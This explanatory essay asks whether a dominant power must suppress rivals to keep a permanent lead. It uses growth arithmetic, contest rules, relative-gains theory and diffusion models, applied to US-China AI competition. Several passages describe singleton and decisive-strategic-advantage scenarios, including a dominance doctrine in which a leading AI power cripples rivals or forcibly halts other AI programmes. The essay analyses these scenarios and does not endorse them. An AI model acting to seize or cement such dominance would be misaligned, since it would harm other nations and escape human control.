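# Relative and absolute advantage: does a permanent lead require holding rivals down?

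## The argument that a permanent lead means holding rivals down

A party's absolute strength is what it can do, regardless of what others have. Its relative strength is how that compares with what others can do. The first can rise while the second falls, as when a state grows richer every year but becomes less secure because a neighbour is growing richer faster. Some writers on great-power rivalry, and lately on advanced artificial intelligence, conclude that if power is relative and rivals' growth compounds, a dominant power cannot rely on its own progress to stay dominant for ever. They argue that it must sooner or later hold down the resources and technology of others. The dominant power may be a state, a bloc of allies or a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human.

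Suppose a country produces $10 trillion of goods and services a year and its nearest rival produces $1 trillion. The larger country's output grows by 2% a year and the rival's by 4%. After 115 years, each produces roughly $100 trillion, though nothing has gone wrong in the larger country. The ratio of its output to the rival's falls from the start, but a government watching the gap in dollars would be reassured for most of the period, because that gap grows from $9 trillion to more than $25 trillion over the first eighty years before it begins to close.

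Call the strongest party the leader, and any other party that could come to threaten its position a rival. The lead is the leader's strength divided by the rival's, so in this example it begins at ten. The lag is how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. A permanent lead is one that stays above some required size at every future time, and suppression is deliberate action that keeps a rival's resources or technology below what they would otherwise be. (Economists use "absolute advantage" for something else, the ability to make a good with fewer inputs. The argument about dominance does not depend on that sense.)

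### Supremacy as an ability

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) called the limiting case of dominance a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine, or a population whose members have all come to hold the same basic values. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within its reach, because those colonies could become rivals.

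Bostrom's other term, "decisive strategic advantage", from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a position that a party might use to get there. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the definition as a superiority, technological and otherwise, sufficient for "complete world domination". This is a relative advantage, not an absolute level of capability. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have allowed its owner to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The same entry treats domination as a much higher bar than the power to destroy, since domination may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones.

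Both definitions describe what a party is able to do, and neither requires the party to do it all the time, or at all. Bostrom describes a superintelligent singleton that its inhabitants would hardly notice. It would be a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions, such as basic security, under which many different independent agents pursue their own ends. Bostrom also says only that an agency with a decisive technological lead *could* use it to stop others from catching up, especially in the areas that matter for its security. Having that power does not require the agency to hold others back in general.

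*Paths to singleton*, an online essay on how such an order might arise, goes further and says that an established singleton would have both the ability and an adequate incentive to suppress competitors. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a similar expectation as common in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches capable humans at every kind of mental work): whoever builds it first will pull away, cripple rivals who were only slightly behind, and so make their lead permanent. Showing that a leader would have to suppress rivals, not just that it could, requires a further argument.

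### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows.

1. The leader's security depends on relative strength. No amount of absolute strength makes it safe if a rival has as much.
2. Left alone, rivals narrow the lead.
3. The lead must hold at every future time.
4. The leader cannot keep ahead by its own growth alone.

Conclusion: the leader must hold its rivals' growth down.

Each premise contributes to the argument. Without the first, the country with $100 trillion in the example has no reason to object, since it is ten times richer than it was. The third makes even a slow loss unacceptable; without it, a government that plans for the next thirty years could reasonably do nothing about a 115-year erosion. The fourth rules out the obvious reply that the leading country could keep its lead by growing faster.

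The second premise concerns what would happen if the leader did not interfere, which is hard to observe when leaders do interfere. It is also the premise most easily misread, because it must assert that the lead would shrink below the size security requires, and not merely that it would shrink. A rival might narrow the lead for decades and then settle at half the leader's strength. If the leader only needs to be one and a half times as strong as the rival, that narrowing never becomes a threat. The size of the required lead depends on how strength turns into victory.

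The last step of the argument also has a gap. Even if all four premises hold, suppression follows only if no alternative would work. The conclusion would not follow if both sides could enforce a treaty, if the leader could merge with its rival, or if defences were so good that parity was no longer dangerous. The argument is therefore best read as a challenge. Anyone who thinks a permanent lead is compatible with leaving rivals alone has to say which premise is false or name an alternative to suppression.

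### What compounding does to a lead

Suppose the leader grows at a constant rate gL and the rival at a constant rate gR. Growth at a constant rate is exponential. After t years the leader's strength is its starting strength multiplied by e^(gL·t), where e is about 2.718, and the rival's is its own starting strength multiplied by e^(gR·t). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the lead:

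lead at time t = starting lead × e^((gL − gR)t)

Parity comes when the lead equals one. Taking natural logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives

time to parity = ln(starting lead) / (gR − gL)

A rival that grows two percentage points faster than the leader closes a tenfold gap in ln(10) / 0.02 years. Since ln(10) is about 2.30, that is about 115 years, as in the example.

| Starting lead | Equal growth rates | Rival 1 point faster | Rival 2 points faster | Rival 5 points faster |
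|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | never | 69 years | 35 years | 14 years |
| 10 to 1 | never | 230 years | 115 years | 46 years |
| 100 to 1 | never | 461 years | 230 years | 92 years |

(These figures assume that growth compounds continuously. With compounding once a year they come out a few per cent longer.)

The column for equal growth rates shows that a leader keeps its relative lead when both countries grow at the same rate, contrary to the popular version of the argument, in which compounding itself erodes leads. If both grow at 2%, a leader that starts ten times as strong is still ten times as strong after a thousand years, and the gap in dollars has become enormous. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* gives the example of the American economy, which is eight times the size of the British one and will remain so for as long as both grow exponentially at the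 same rate. A relative lead shrinks only if rivals grow faster than the leader. The second premise therefore needs a reason why they should grow faster, for instance that copying is cheaper than inventing, and not just the observation that they grow.

The table also shows that a large lead gives little protection. A leader a hundred times as strong as its rival keeps its lead only twice as long as a leader ten times as strong, because ln(100) is twice ln(10). Every further tenfold increase adds the same number of years. Halving the difference in growth rates, by contrast, doubles the time to parity whatever the starting lead. A leader with a tenfold lead and a rival growing two points faster can therefore gain another 115 years either by becoming ten times stronger overnight or by closing the growth gap by one percentage point, whether by raising its own rate or lowering the rival's. This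 gives a leader that plans in centuries a reason to care about its rivals' growth rates.

In this simple case, the leader can keep a safe lead without impoverishing the rival or stopping its growth. Suppose the leader needs to be three times as strong as the rival to feel safe. If it starts ten times as strong and the rival grows two percentage points faster, the lead falls to three to one after about 60 years. Until then, the leader doesn't need to do anything. After that, if it cannot speed up its own growth, it has to hold the rival to 2% growth instead of 4%. At 2%, the rival still becomes ten times richer every 115 years.

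The restriction has no end date and its effect compounds, so it is more severe than it sounds. After 115 years the rival has a tenth of the output it would otherwise have had, and after 230 years a hundredth. A rival that can foresee this has a strong motive to resist while resistance is still easy.

In the formulas, adding two points to the leader's growth affects the lead exactly as much as taking two points from the rival's. This matters for the fourth premise because a preference for suppression then has to rest on some fact about the world, such as a ceiling on the leader's own growth or a tendency for its discoveries to leak to the rival. The formulas also simplify by assuming constant growth rates. If growth accelerates as a party becomes stronger, a small lead can widen without suppression.

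### The same lead as a lag

In technology people more often measure a lead in time. The conversion is simple while the leader's growth rate g has been steady. If the rival stands today where the leader stood some years ago, then the leader has since grown by a factor equal to the lead, and the time that took is

lag = ln(lead) / g

A tenfold lead is a little over three doublings, so the faster the growth, the shorter the lag. The lag is about a hundred years for an economy that doubles every thirty years, roughly the historical pace that Forethought gives, and about three years and four months for a technology that doubles every year.

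A rival's lag can differ from the time it needs to catch up. In the opening example, the leader grows at 2%, so its tenfold lead is a lag of 115 years. The time to parity is also 115 years, but only because the rival's extra growth equals the leader's growth rate. If both countries grew at 2%, the lag would still be 115 years, but the rival would never catch up.

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI (2026)) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI used a method from educational testing to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on a scale where 200 more points means three times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and the best American model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, a lead of about twelve to one in odds. Yet CAISI put the lag at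 only about eight months, because GPT-5, released eight months earlier, performed about as well as DeepSeek's new model. For both figures to hold, the odds at the American frontier must have doubled a little faster than every ten weeks. In an economy growing at 2% a year, a twelvefold lead would correspond to a lag of more than 120 years.

The rivalry looks different again on other measures. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Part of the discrepancy comes from the tests. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, where neither had much room left to improve, but 78% and 44% respectively on a software task that CAISI had kept private.

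Inputs are no easier to compare. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, estimated that the United States led at the AI frontier by about six months. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) also reports his estimate that China makes about 4% as many chips as the American designer Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%. The American lead in chips is therefore 25 to 1 by production or 2.5 to 1 by effective access. If China's supply grew ten percentage points a year faster than America's, the larger lead would last 32 years and the smaller one nine.

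The conversion between lead and lag also explains how someone can believe that a lead of a few months might decide everything. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) starts from the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead that Aschenbrenner puts at 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. It then supposes that superintelligent AI would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If progress runs ten times as fast, advances that used to take 20 to 30 years take two or three, and Aschenbrenner expects a lead of "a year or two or three" to be as decisive as the coalition's was. If progress were faster still, months might be enough. The arithmetic is sound, but the Gulf War can't show whether progress will run that fast or whether its results would reach armies in the field at the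 same speed.

### Who relies on a durable lead in AI

In 2022, American policy moved towards seeking a larger technological lead. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the United States had to revisit its old premise of keeping "relative" advantages over competitors in certain key technologies. Under the old "sliding scale" for export controls, staying a couple of generations ahead was enough. For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, the aim was now "as large of a lead as possible". Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, treat the speech as an explicit break with earlier policy.

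The terms are confusing because the largest possible lead is still a relative advantage. The goal changed from staying a couple of generations ahead to leading by as much as possible. A leader content with a fixed lead can let its rival improve as fast as it does, but one that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to slow its rival, however far behind the rival is. Only one of the speech's four pillars, the protection of technology, concerned slowing rivals; the others were investment, talent and alliances. Under that pillar, Sullivan cited the sanctions on Russia as evidence that export controls could, over time, degrade an adversary's military capabilities. The strategy therefore aimed both to raise the leader's own growth rate and to lower its rival's.

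In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the underlying belief the "Durable Lead Assumption", meaning that a temporary burst of speed can become a lasting gap that rivals cannot quickly close. Abiri finds this assumption in the executive order where the Trump administration pledged to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and in Google's advice to the government on how to make America's lead last.

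*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme version, which it calls the dominance doctrine, without endorsing it. On this view, AI systems will take over AI research, after which any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. The leader then acquires weapons that neutralise its opponents' defences at little cost, and can forcibly stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by attack. The doctrine denies the second and fourth premises of the four-premise argument, since the leader pulls away by its own growth, but it still ends in suppression. According to the paper, stopping the other programmes is what would "permanently cement" the winner's position. So a self-reinforcing lead, if such a thing is possible, removes one reason for holding rivals down, but the leader would still be tempted to do it.

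Aschenbrenner's proposal is narrower. He argues that the United States and its allies should use a healthy lead to enforce a non-proliferation regime like the one for nuclear weapons, and offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits in return. This would suppress one dangerous technology and compensate the countries that go without it, which is very different from keeping them poor.

Abiri rejects the idea of a durable lead on evidence that includes a real tenfold advantage. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it drew $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. Yet on a leaderboard where users compare chatbots' answers, the top American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Sullivan has since accepted part of this view. In *The Tech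 High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that Washington assumed for decades that its technological lead was durable, "perhaps even self-sustaining", and that events did not bear this out. The essay still defends the controls on advanced chips, and it rejects the picture of a race with a finish line: "This contest has no end date." A contest without an end comes close to the third premise, but Sullivan's aim is not simply to beat China, and Sullivan would consider a lead a failure if it did not make Americans more secure or better off.

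Abiri's figures show that a tenfold lead in inputs can produce a far smaller lead in results, but not that the lead is disappearing. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to the research group Epoch AI. CAISI's eight months and Sullivan's six fall inside that range. According to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, behind newer American releases. Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted there, called the gap "narrow and fragile", and it may be. But the lag has stayed around the same length for three years, as one would expect if both sides were improving at about the same rate, and at equal rates a lead does not erode. The record is also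 not a clean test of the second premise, because the United States was restricting China's access to chips for the whole period. Nobody knows what the lag would have been without those restrictions.

Some doubters question the goal instead. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argues that the United States "doesn't need to be the uncontested global leader" to benefit fully from AI, and only needs to avoid becoming a clear laggard. That is plausible for prosperity, since a cure or a cheaper source of energy is valuable even if other countries have it too, but it does not address the fear of conquest.

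Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that worry more directly. They suggest that people who want to race to AGI imagine some level of AI that dominates every level below it, even the one just below. Progress may be more continuous. If levels of capability were numbered, a party at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Rivals who are falling behind can also steal or imitate the leader's models, or sabotage its data centres, before the gap grows that large. On this account, a seven-month lead could last for decades without ever being large enough for the leader to dominate anyone.

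## How relative strength decides who prevails

The argument's first premise, that power is relative, is at least as old as Thomas Hobbes. He wrote in *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640) that one man's power resists and hinders the effects of another's, so power is no more than "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Equal powers that oppose each other cancel, and only a surplus has any effect. If two equally strong people push on opposite sides of a door, it doesn't move, and it still wouldn't if both became ten times stronger.

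Hobbes's reason also limits the claim, because powers cancel only where they oppose each other. His list of powers includes nutrition and knowledge as well as riches and friendship, and one person's good digestion takes nothing away from anyone else. The premise therefore applies to conflict and the threat of conflict, and has little bearing on prosperity.

Hobbes was also vague about how to measure an "excess" of strength. Taken literally, it is the difference between two strengths, so 100 against 50 and 1,000 against 950 both give an excess of 50, though few generals would think the two positions equally good. Testing the premise requires a contest rule, a formula that turns two parties' strengths into the chance that each prevails.

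### Three contest rules

Let L be the leader's strength, R the rival's, and p the chance that the leader prevails. Under the ratio rule, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced to study lobbying,

p = L^m / (L^m + R^m)

The odds in the leader's favour are then the lead raised to the power m. A leader twice as strong as its rival has odds of two to one when m is 1 and four to one when m is 2. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) describes m as a measure of how noisy the contest is. As m approaches zero, the odds approach even regardless of the lead, and as m grows without limit, the stronger side becomes certain to win.

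The size of lead that a leader needs depends heavily on m:

| Chance of prevailing that the leader wants | Lead needed if m = 1 | If m = 2 | If m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 31.6 | 5.6 |

Some disagreements about AI are really disagreements about m. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a party at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If those levels were strengths, a 99% chance of beating level 15 would require an m of about 7. The same chance of beating level 29 would require an m of about 136, at which luck would play almost no part in the contest.

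Under the difference rule, the gap between the two strengths decides the outcome:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(L − R)))

The parameter k sets how much each unit of superiority affects the outcome. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) proposed this formula as an alternative to Tullock's, arguing that economists had looked only at ratios.

Under the threshold rule, the outcome changes abruptly when the rival's strength passes some level T. Above T, the rival can do unacceptable harm to the leader, however strong the leader is. Nuclear deterrence is the standard example. A country doesn't need as many warheads as its enemy if enough of its own would survive a first strike to destroy the enemy's cities.

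Suppose the leader has a strength of 100 and the rival 50, with m = 2, k = 0.02 and T = 80. The table shows what happens if both strengths then double, or if both increase by 50.

| | 100 against 50 | Both double: 200 against 100 | Both gain 50: 150 against 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio rule: leader's chance | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Difference rule: leader's chance | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Threshold rule: can the rival do unacceptable harm? | no | yes | yes |

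If the leader and its rival both double their strength, the leader is as safe as before under the ratio rule, safer under the difference rule, and no longer safe under the threshold rule. Jia and colleagues explain that each party's chances of winning stay the same under the ratio rule if everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number, and under the difference rule if everyone adds the same amount of effort.

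The two rules give opposite trends for the two countries from the start of the argument, whose outputs are $10 trillion and $1 trillion. If output is treated as strength, the leader's chance of prevailing under the ratio rule (with m still at 2) falls from 0.99 to about 0.8 over the first eighty years, because the poorer country grows faster. Under the difference rule (with k at 0.2 per trillion dollars), it rises from 0.86 to 0.99, because the dollar gap widens. The government that was reassured by the dollar gap would have been right under the difference rule, at least for those eighty years.

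Jia and colleagues note that the difference rule becomes the ratio rule if one measures strength on a logarithmic scale. CAISI scores AI models on such a scale, so a constant gap in scores is a constant ratio of odds, not a constant gap in an underlying quantity like money or troops.

### When each rule applies

Hirshleifer expected the ratio rule to fit conflicts under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference rule fits better where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted, so the loser need not lose everything. A party that commits nothing has no chance under the ratio rule, even against a tiny force, but under the difference rule with k = 0.02 it still has a 12% chance against a force of 100. Hirshleifer also allows p to mean a share of the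 prize, so the 12% could be the part of a conquered country that the conqueror never finds and extracts.

Hirshleifer's other argument for the difference rule is that an extra battalion matters most when the armies are nearly equal. The difference rule's curve is steepest exactly at equality, while the ratio rule's is steepest below it, at 58% of the opponent's force when m is 2. Hirshleifer cites Trevor Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, where the steepest point was usually slightly away from equality. Dupuy attributed the shift to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit. This evidence supports the difference rule less than it seems to, because the ratio rule can produce nearly the same curve. If m is 10, its steepest point is at 98% of the opponent's force.

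The rules also differ on whether peace can last. Suppose two parties spend nothing on conflict and share a prize equally. Under the ratio rule, either could take the whole prize by spending the smallest possible amount, so the peace would break down at once. Under the difference rule, the first unit of effort brings only a small gain. With k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100, that gain only equals the effort spent, so neither side has a reason to start. Hirshleifer considers it a crucial flaw of the ratio model that it rules out peace, which does sometimes occur.

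The ratio model also rules out one side giving up, though that happens too. In Hirshleifer's example under the difference rule, one party values the prize at 400 and the other at 100, again with k = 0.04. The first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, yet the second still ends up with about 7% of the prize. A leader in that position does not have to hold its rival down, because the rival has decided that competing isn't worth it. But that decision depends on how much each side has at stake, and a rival that came to value supremacy as much as the leader does would have no reason to give up.

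It is still unclear which rule would govern a struggle for permanent dominance. Oceans, mountains and tired armies have often given weaker states the refuges and respite that the difference rule assumes. A superintelligent machine that never tired and could find every hiding place might remove these protections and bring conflict closer to the ratio rule. That would hurt a leader that had been relying on the size of the gap in strength.

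In real conflicts, the sides also commit only part of their strength. If both sides in the example commit a tenth of what they have, the leader's chance of prevailing is still 0.80 under the ratio rule, but only 0.52 under the difference rule. Under the difference rule, then, a leader benefits from a large absolute advantage only if it is willing to use it.

### Safety without a lead

The threshold rule contradicts the premise in two ways. First, a very large lead may not be enough. If the threshold T is 80, a leader with a strength of 1,000 can't prevent a rival with a strength of 81 from doing unacceptable harm. Second, a lead may be unnecessary. If the leader has its own deterrent, a rival that overtakes it still can't conquer it without suffering unacceptable harm. According to the premise, no amount of absolute strength makes a leader safe against an equal, but enough strength for a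 working deterrent does. A deterrent protects the leader's survival but not its supremacy, so a leader whose rivals had deterrents would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

This argument depends heavily on T staying the same whatever the leader has. If the leader could build defences that stopped most incoming missiles, the rival would need more missiles to do the same harm, and T would rise. If T always rose in proportion to the leader's strength, the outcome would again depend on the ratio between the two sides' strengths. If T is fixed, the leader has a strong reason to act before the rival reaches it and much less reason afterwards, when trying to hold the rival down could provoke the harm the leader meant to avoid.

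An advantage for the defender would also make parity less dangerous. Jia and colleagues describe a version of the ratio rule that weights each side's effort separately. Economists have used it to model lawsuits in which the side telling the truth has an easier job, and it can also represent a war in which attacking is harder than defending. If the defender's effort counts four times as much as the attacker's, a leader defending against an equally strong rival would have a 0.80 chance of prevailing.

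A contest may also end in a draw. Another formula that Jia and colleagues discuss adds a constant, s, to the two strengths in the denominator, and the constant's share of the total is the chance of a draw. Under the ratio rule with m = 2 and s = 2,500, a leader with a strength of 100 against a rival's 50 has a 0.67 chance of winning, the rival has a 0.17 chance, and the chance of a draw is also 0.17. After both strengths double, the figures are 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05. The growth helps a leader that wants to conquer its rival, but it slightly harms one that only wants to avoid defeat, because the rival's chance of winning also rises. The lead is two to one throughout, so whether relative strength is all that matters depends partly on the leader's goal.

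### Rivals who combine

Suppose now that the leader has a strength of 100 and faces four rivals of 30 each. With m = 2, it has a 0.92 chance of beating any one of them alone, but a 0.41 chance if the four fight as a single force of 120. The difference rule with k = 0.02 gives similar chances, 0.80 against one and 0.40 against all four.

If all five fight each other, the leader does much better than against the alliance. Hirshleifer gives versions of both rules for any number of contestants. In the ratio version, each party's strength is raised to the power m and then divided by the sum for all parties. The leader's chance is 10,000 / (10,000 + 4 × 900), or 0.74. The rivals have the same total strength in both cases, but four separate squares of 30 add up to 3,600 and the square of 120 is 14,400. (If m were 1, the leader's chance would be 0.45 either way.)

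The many-party ratio rule excludes alliances by assumption. Economists derive it partly from the condition that the outcome between any two parties depends only on their own efforts, whatever third parties do. An alliance breaks that condition, so the formula can handle one only by treating the allies as a single contestant. This assumes that the allies combine their full strength, with no quarrels over command and nobody leaving the fighting to the others. The figure for real alliances probably lies between 0.41 and 0.74.

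Alliances are a problem for a leader that wants to stay on top forever because they can form quickly. The tenfold lead in the opening example takes 115 years to disappear, but a lead over four separate rivals can disappear when they sign a treaty, even if none of them has grown. Allied rivals can also reach a threshold by combining their strength. If inflicting unacceptable harm takes a strength of 80, none of the four can do it alone, but any three can do it together.

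A leader can recruit allies instead of suppressing rivals. Hobbes counted "friendship or favour", like riches, among the powers that people acquire. If the leader wins over one of the four rivals, its side has 130 against 90, and with m = 2 its chance of prevailing is 0.68 even if the other three unite. The new ally keeps its 30, though, and could change sides again.

### When a partner's larger gain matters

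In a closely related debate, scholars of international relations have argued about whether a state should refuse a deal that would benefit both sides but benefit its partner more. Structural realists, who explain states' behaviour by the lack of any authority above them, hold that fear of the partner's larger gain often prevents cooperation. Neoliberal institutionalists, who are more hopeful about treaties and international bodies, assume that states care mainly about their own absolute gains. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) described the situation realists have in mind as a competition in which winning matters more than doing well.

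The two camps had usually treated their disagreement as one about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that concern for relative gains comes from the constraints states face. The blog essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains this by comparing states to firms. A firm behaves differently as a monopolist than among many competitors, but economists do not conclude that it has stopped wanting profit. Similarly, a state might care only about its own welfare and still worry about a neighbour's larger gain if the neighbour could use that gain against it.

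Whether the neighbour would do so depends on the cost of using force. According to E-IR, a website on international relations, cooperation has poor prospects where war costs little and becomes feasible where war is costly. In an invented example, the leader has 100 and the rival 50, and a trade deal would give the leader 10 and the rival 20. Under the ratio rule with m = 2, the deal raises the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.20 to 0.29. If victory is worth 100 to the rival, its expected winnings rise from 20 to 29. If a war would cost the rival 50, it has no reason to attack with or without the deal, and the leader would lose a gain of 10 by refusing. But if a war would cost the rival 25, it could expect to lose 5 by attacking without the deal and to gain 4 by attacking with it, so the leader should refuse.

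Minding a rival's gain for safety's sake is a different motive from the one Hobbes saw in people who reach the top of one field and start on another "as long as in any kind they think themselves behind any other". Someone who enjoys being ahead will mind the gain even when war is impossible, but a leader concerned only with safety can stop minding once war becomes expensive enough. A defence that raises the cost of attack therefore reduces the need to hold rivals down. However, that cost can later fall. If a new weapon brings the cost of war down from 50 to 25, a deal that was harmless at 50 may have strengthened a rival that is now dangerous.

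The possibility of elimination also undermines a common argument for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile. In the blog essay's example, each player loses 15 over three rounds of mutual betrayal and 3 over three rounds of cooperation. This assumes that both players are still there for the later rounds. If one can eliminate the other, they are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma, according to the essay.

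A state can also respond to a rival's gain by arming. *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?* argues that trade leaves a state better off unless it has to spend its entire gain on the military, and that this would usually require a very unequal deal. In the example above, suppose the rival spends a tenth of its gain of 20 on weapons. To stay twice as strong, the leader has to spend twice as much, or 4, which leaves it 6 of its gain of 10. The rival would have to spend a quarter of its gain on weapons before the leader's gain was used up.

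That is a good reply to a leader worried about one deal with a rival of ordinary ambitions. It works less well when the rival uses its gain to build a deterrent, because once the rival has one, the leader cannot restore its position by matching the rival. The reply also assumes that the leader has time to respond.

Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation when there are only two states, but showed that the effect generally weakens as the number of states grows. The leader of 100 and its four rivals of 30 help show why. Suppose the leader makes a deal with one rival that adds 10 to its own strength and 12 to the rival's. The leader falls from 3.3 times that rival's strength to 2.6 times, but rises to 3.7 times the strength of each of the other three, and its strength relative to all four together does not change. If the leader refuses, the rival can make the deal with one of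 the others instead. With only two states, the leader would have no gain over other rivals to offset its loss, and the rival would have no one else to deal with.

In the exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco defended the realist position and accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realists' arguments. Grieco thought Powell's model was constructive but objected that it left out other important reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

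The best reply to Snidal came ten years later, in Mosher's (2003) *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*. Mosher argued that states worry about percentage gains rather than differences in the amounts gained, and that new states now usually appear because an old one breaks up. Under those assumptions, there are many conditions in which an increase in the number of states can leave this worry intact. In the same deal, for example, if the four rivals of 30 had been a single state of 120, its gain of 12 would have been 10%, the same as the leader's. After the break-up, the one that signs the deal gains 40%. Mosher uses this argument to make predictions about cases such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, and about mergers of states such as the European Union.

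Snidal and Mosher in effect disagree about whether states should measure power by differences or by ratios, which is also the difference between Hirshleifer's two rules. If ratios decide conflicts, Mosher's measure is the right one for a leader concerned with its safety. Even if they don't, a leader with only one rival close to it in power can take little reassurance from Snidal's argument, because its situation is close to the two-state world in which he agreed with the realists.

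## How rivals catch up, and how far

The argument's second premise is that rivals narrow the lead if the leader leaves them alone. To do so, they have to grow faster than the leader, and the usual explanation is that they can copy the leader.

### Why a follower can grow faster

Copying usually costs less than discovering. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) collected data on 48 new products from American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, an imitator spent about 65% of what the innovator had spent and took about 70% as long. In roughly one case in seven, though, copying cost at least as much as the original work.

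A follower also has most to copy when it is furthest behind. A country with no telephone network can install the newest kind straight away, while one that already has it must wait for someone to invent a better one. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1997) model this idea in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*. Followers in the model start with the ideas that are cheapest to copy. As those run out, copying gets more expensive and the followers' growth slows towards the leader's.

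Part of a rival's growth is its own, meaning it does not depend on the leader's discoveries. The rest comes from diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology through trade, copying, espionage or published knowledge.

### Where the lead settles

Let d be the natural logarithm of the lead, so that d is zero at parity and about 2.3 when the leader is ten times as strong. The leader grows at a rate g. The rival grows at a rate a on its own, and diffusion adds δ times d, so a rival that is further behind gains more from copying. The logarithm of the lead changes at the difference between the two growth rates:

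rate of change of d = g − a − δd

When d is large, the last term is large too and the lead shrinks. As it shrinks, the rival has less to copy and slows down. The two parties grow at the same rate once

d = (g − a) / δ

Suppose the leader grows at 5% a year, the rival would grow at 2% on its own, and δ is 10% a year. Then d settles at 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.3, which is a lead of e^0.3, or about 1.35 to 1. The rival then also grows at 5% a year, two points from its own efforts and three from copying, and stays six years behind the leader.

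A leader that starts ten times as strong as its rival loses most of its advantage quickly. The lead falls to 3:1 after about nine years and 2:1 after 16, but it takes 29 years to reach 1.5:1 and never falls below 1.35:1. A government that extrapolated from the first nine years would expect the rival to overtake it within another decade.

The settled lead depends heavily on how fast technology spreads. With the leader still growing at 5%:

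| Rate of diffusion (δ) | No own growth | Own growth of 2% | Own growth of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 12.2 | 4.48 | 1.65 |
| 5% a year | 2.72 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 10% a year | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.11 |
| 20% a year | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.05 |

In this model, whether the second premise is true depends on how large a lead security requires. Under the ratio rule with m = 2, a leader three times as strong as its rival has a 90% chance of prevailing. If δ is 2% and the rival's own growth is 2%, a tenfold lead shrinks for centuries but never falls below 4.48 to 1, so the leader can leave the rival alone. If δ is 10%, the leader's chance of prevailing eventually falls to 65%.

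The model also suggests that a leader cannot keep widening its lead by growing faster. If the leader raises its growth from 5% to 6%, the lead settles at 1.49 instead of 1.35, because the rival copies the extra discoveries and eventually grows at 6% as well.

Nelson and Phelps (1966) proposed the original version in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They compared the technology in use with the best technology known, and assumed that the technology in use improves at a rate proportional to the percentage gap between the two. Education determines how fast new technology spreads, because an educated farmer, for instance, can judge sooner whether a new seed is worth planting. The follower in their model discovers nothing of its own. Its technology eventually improves as fast as the frontier but stays behind it, and better education narrows the gap without closing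 it. If the frontier advances by 5% a year and the diffusion rate is 10%, their formula gives a long-run lead of 1.5 to 1, compared with 1.65 to 1 for the logarithmic version.

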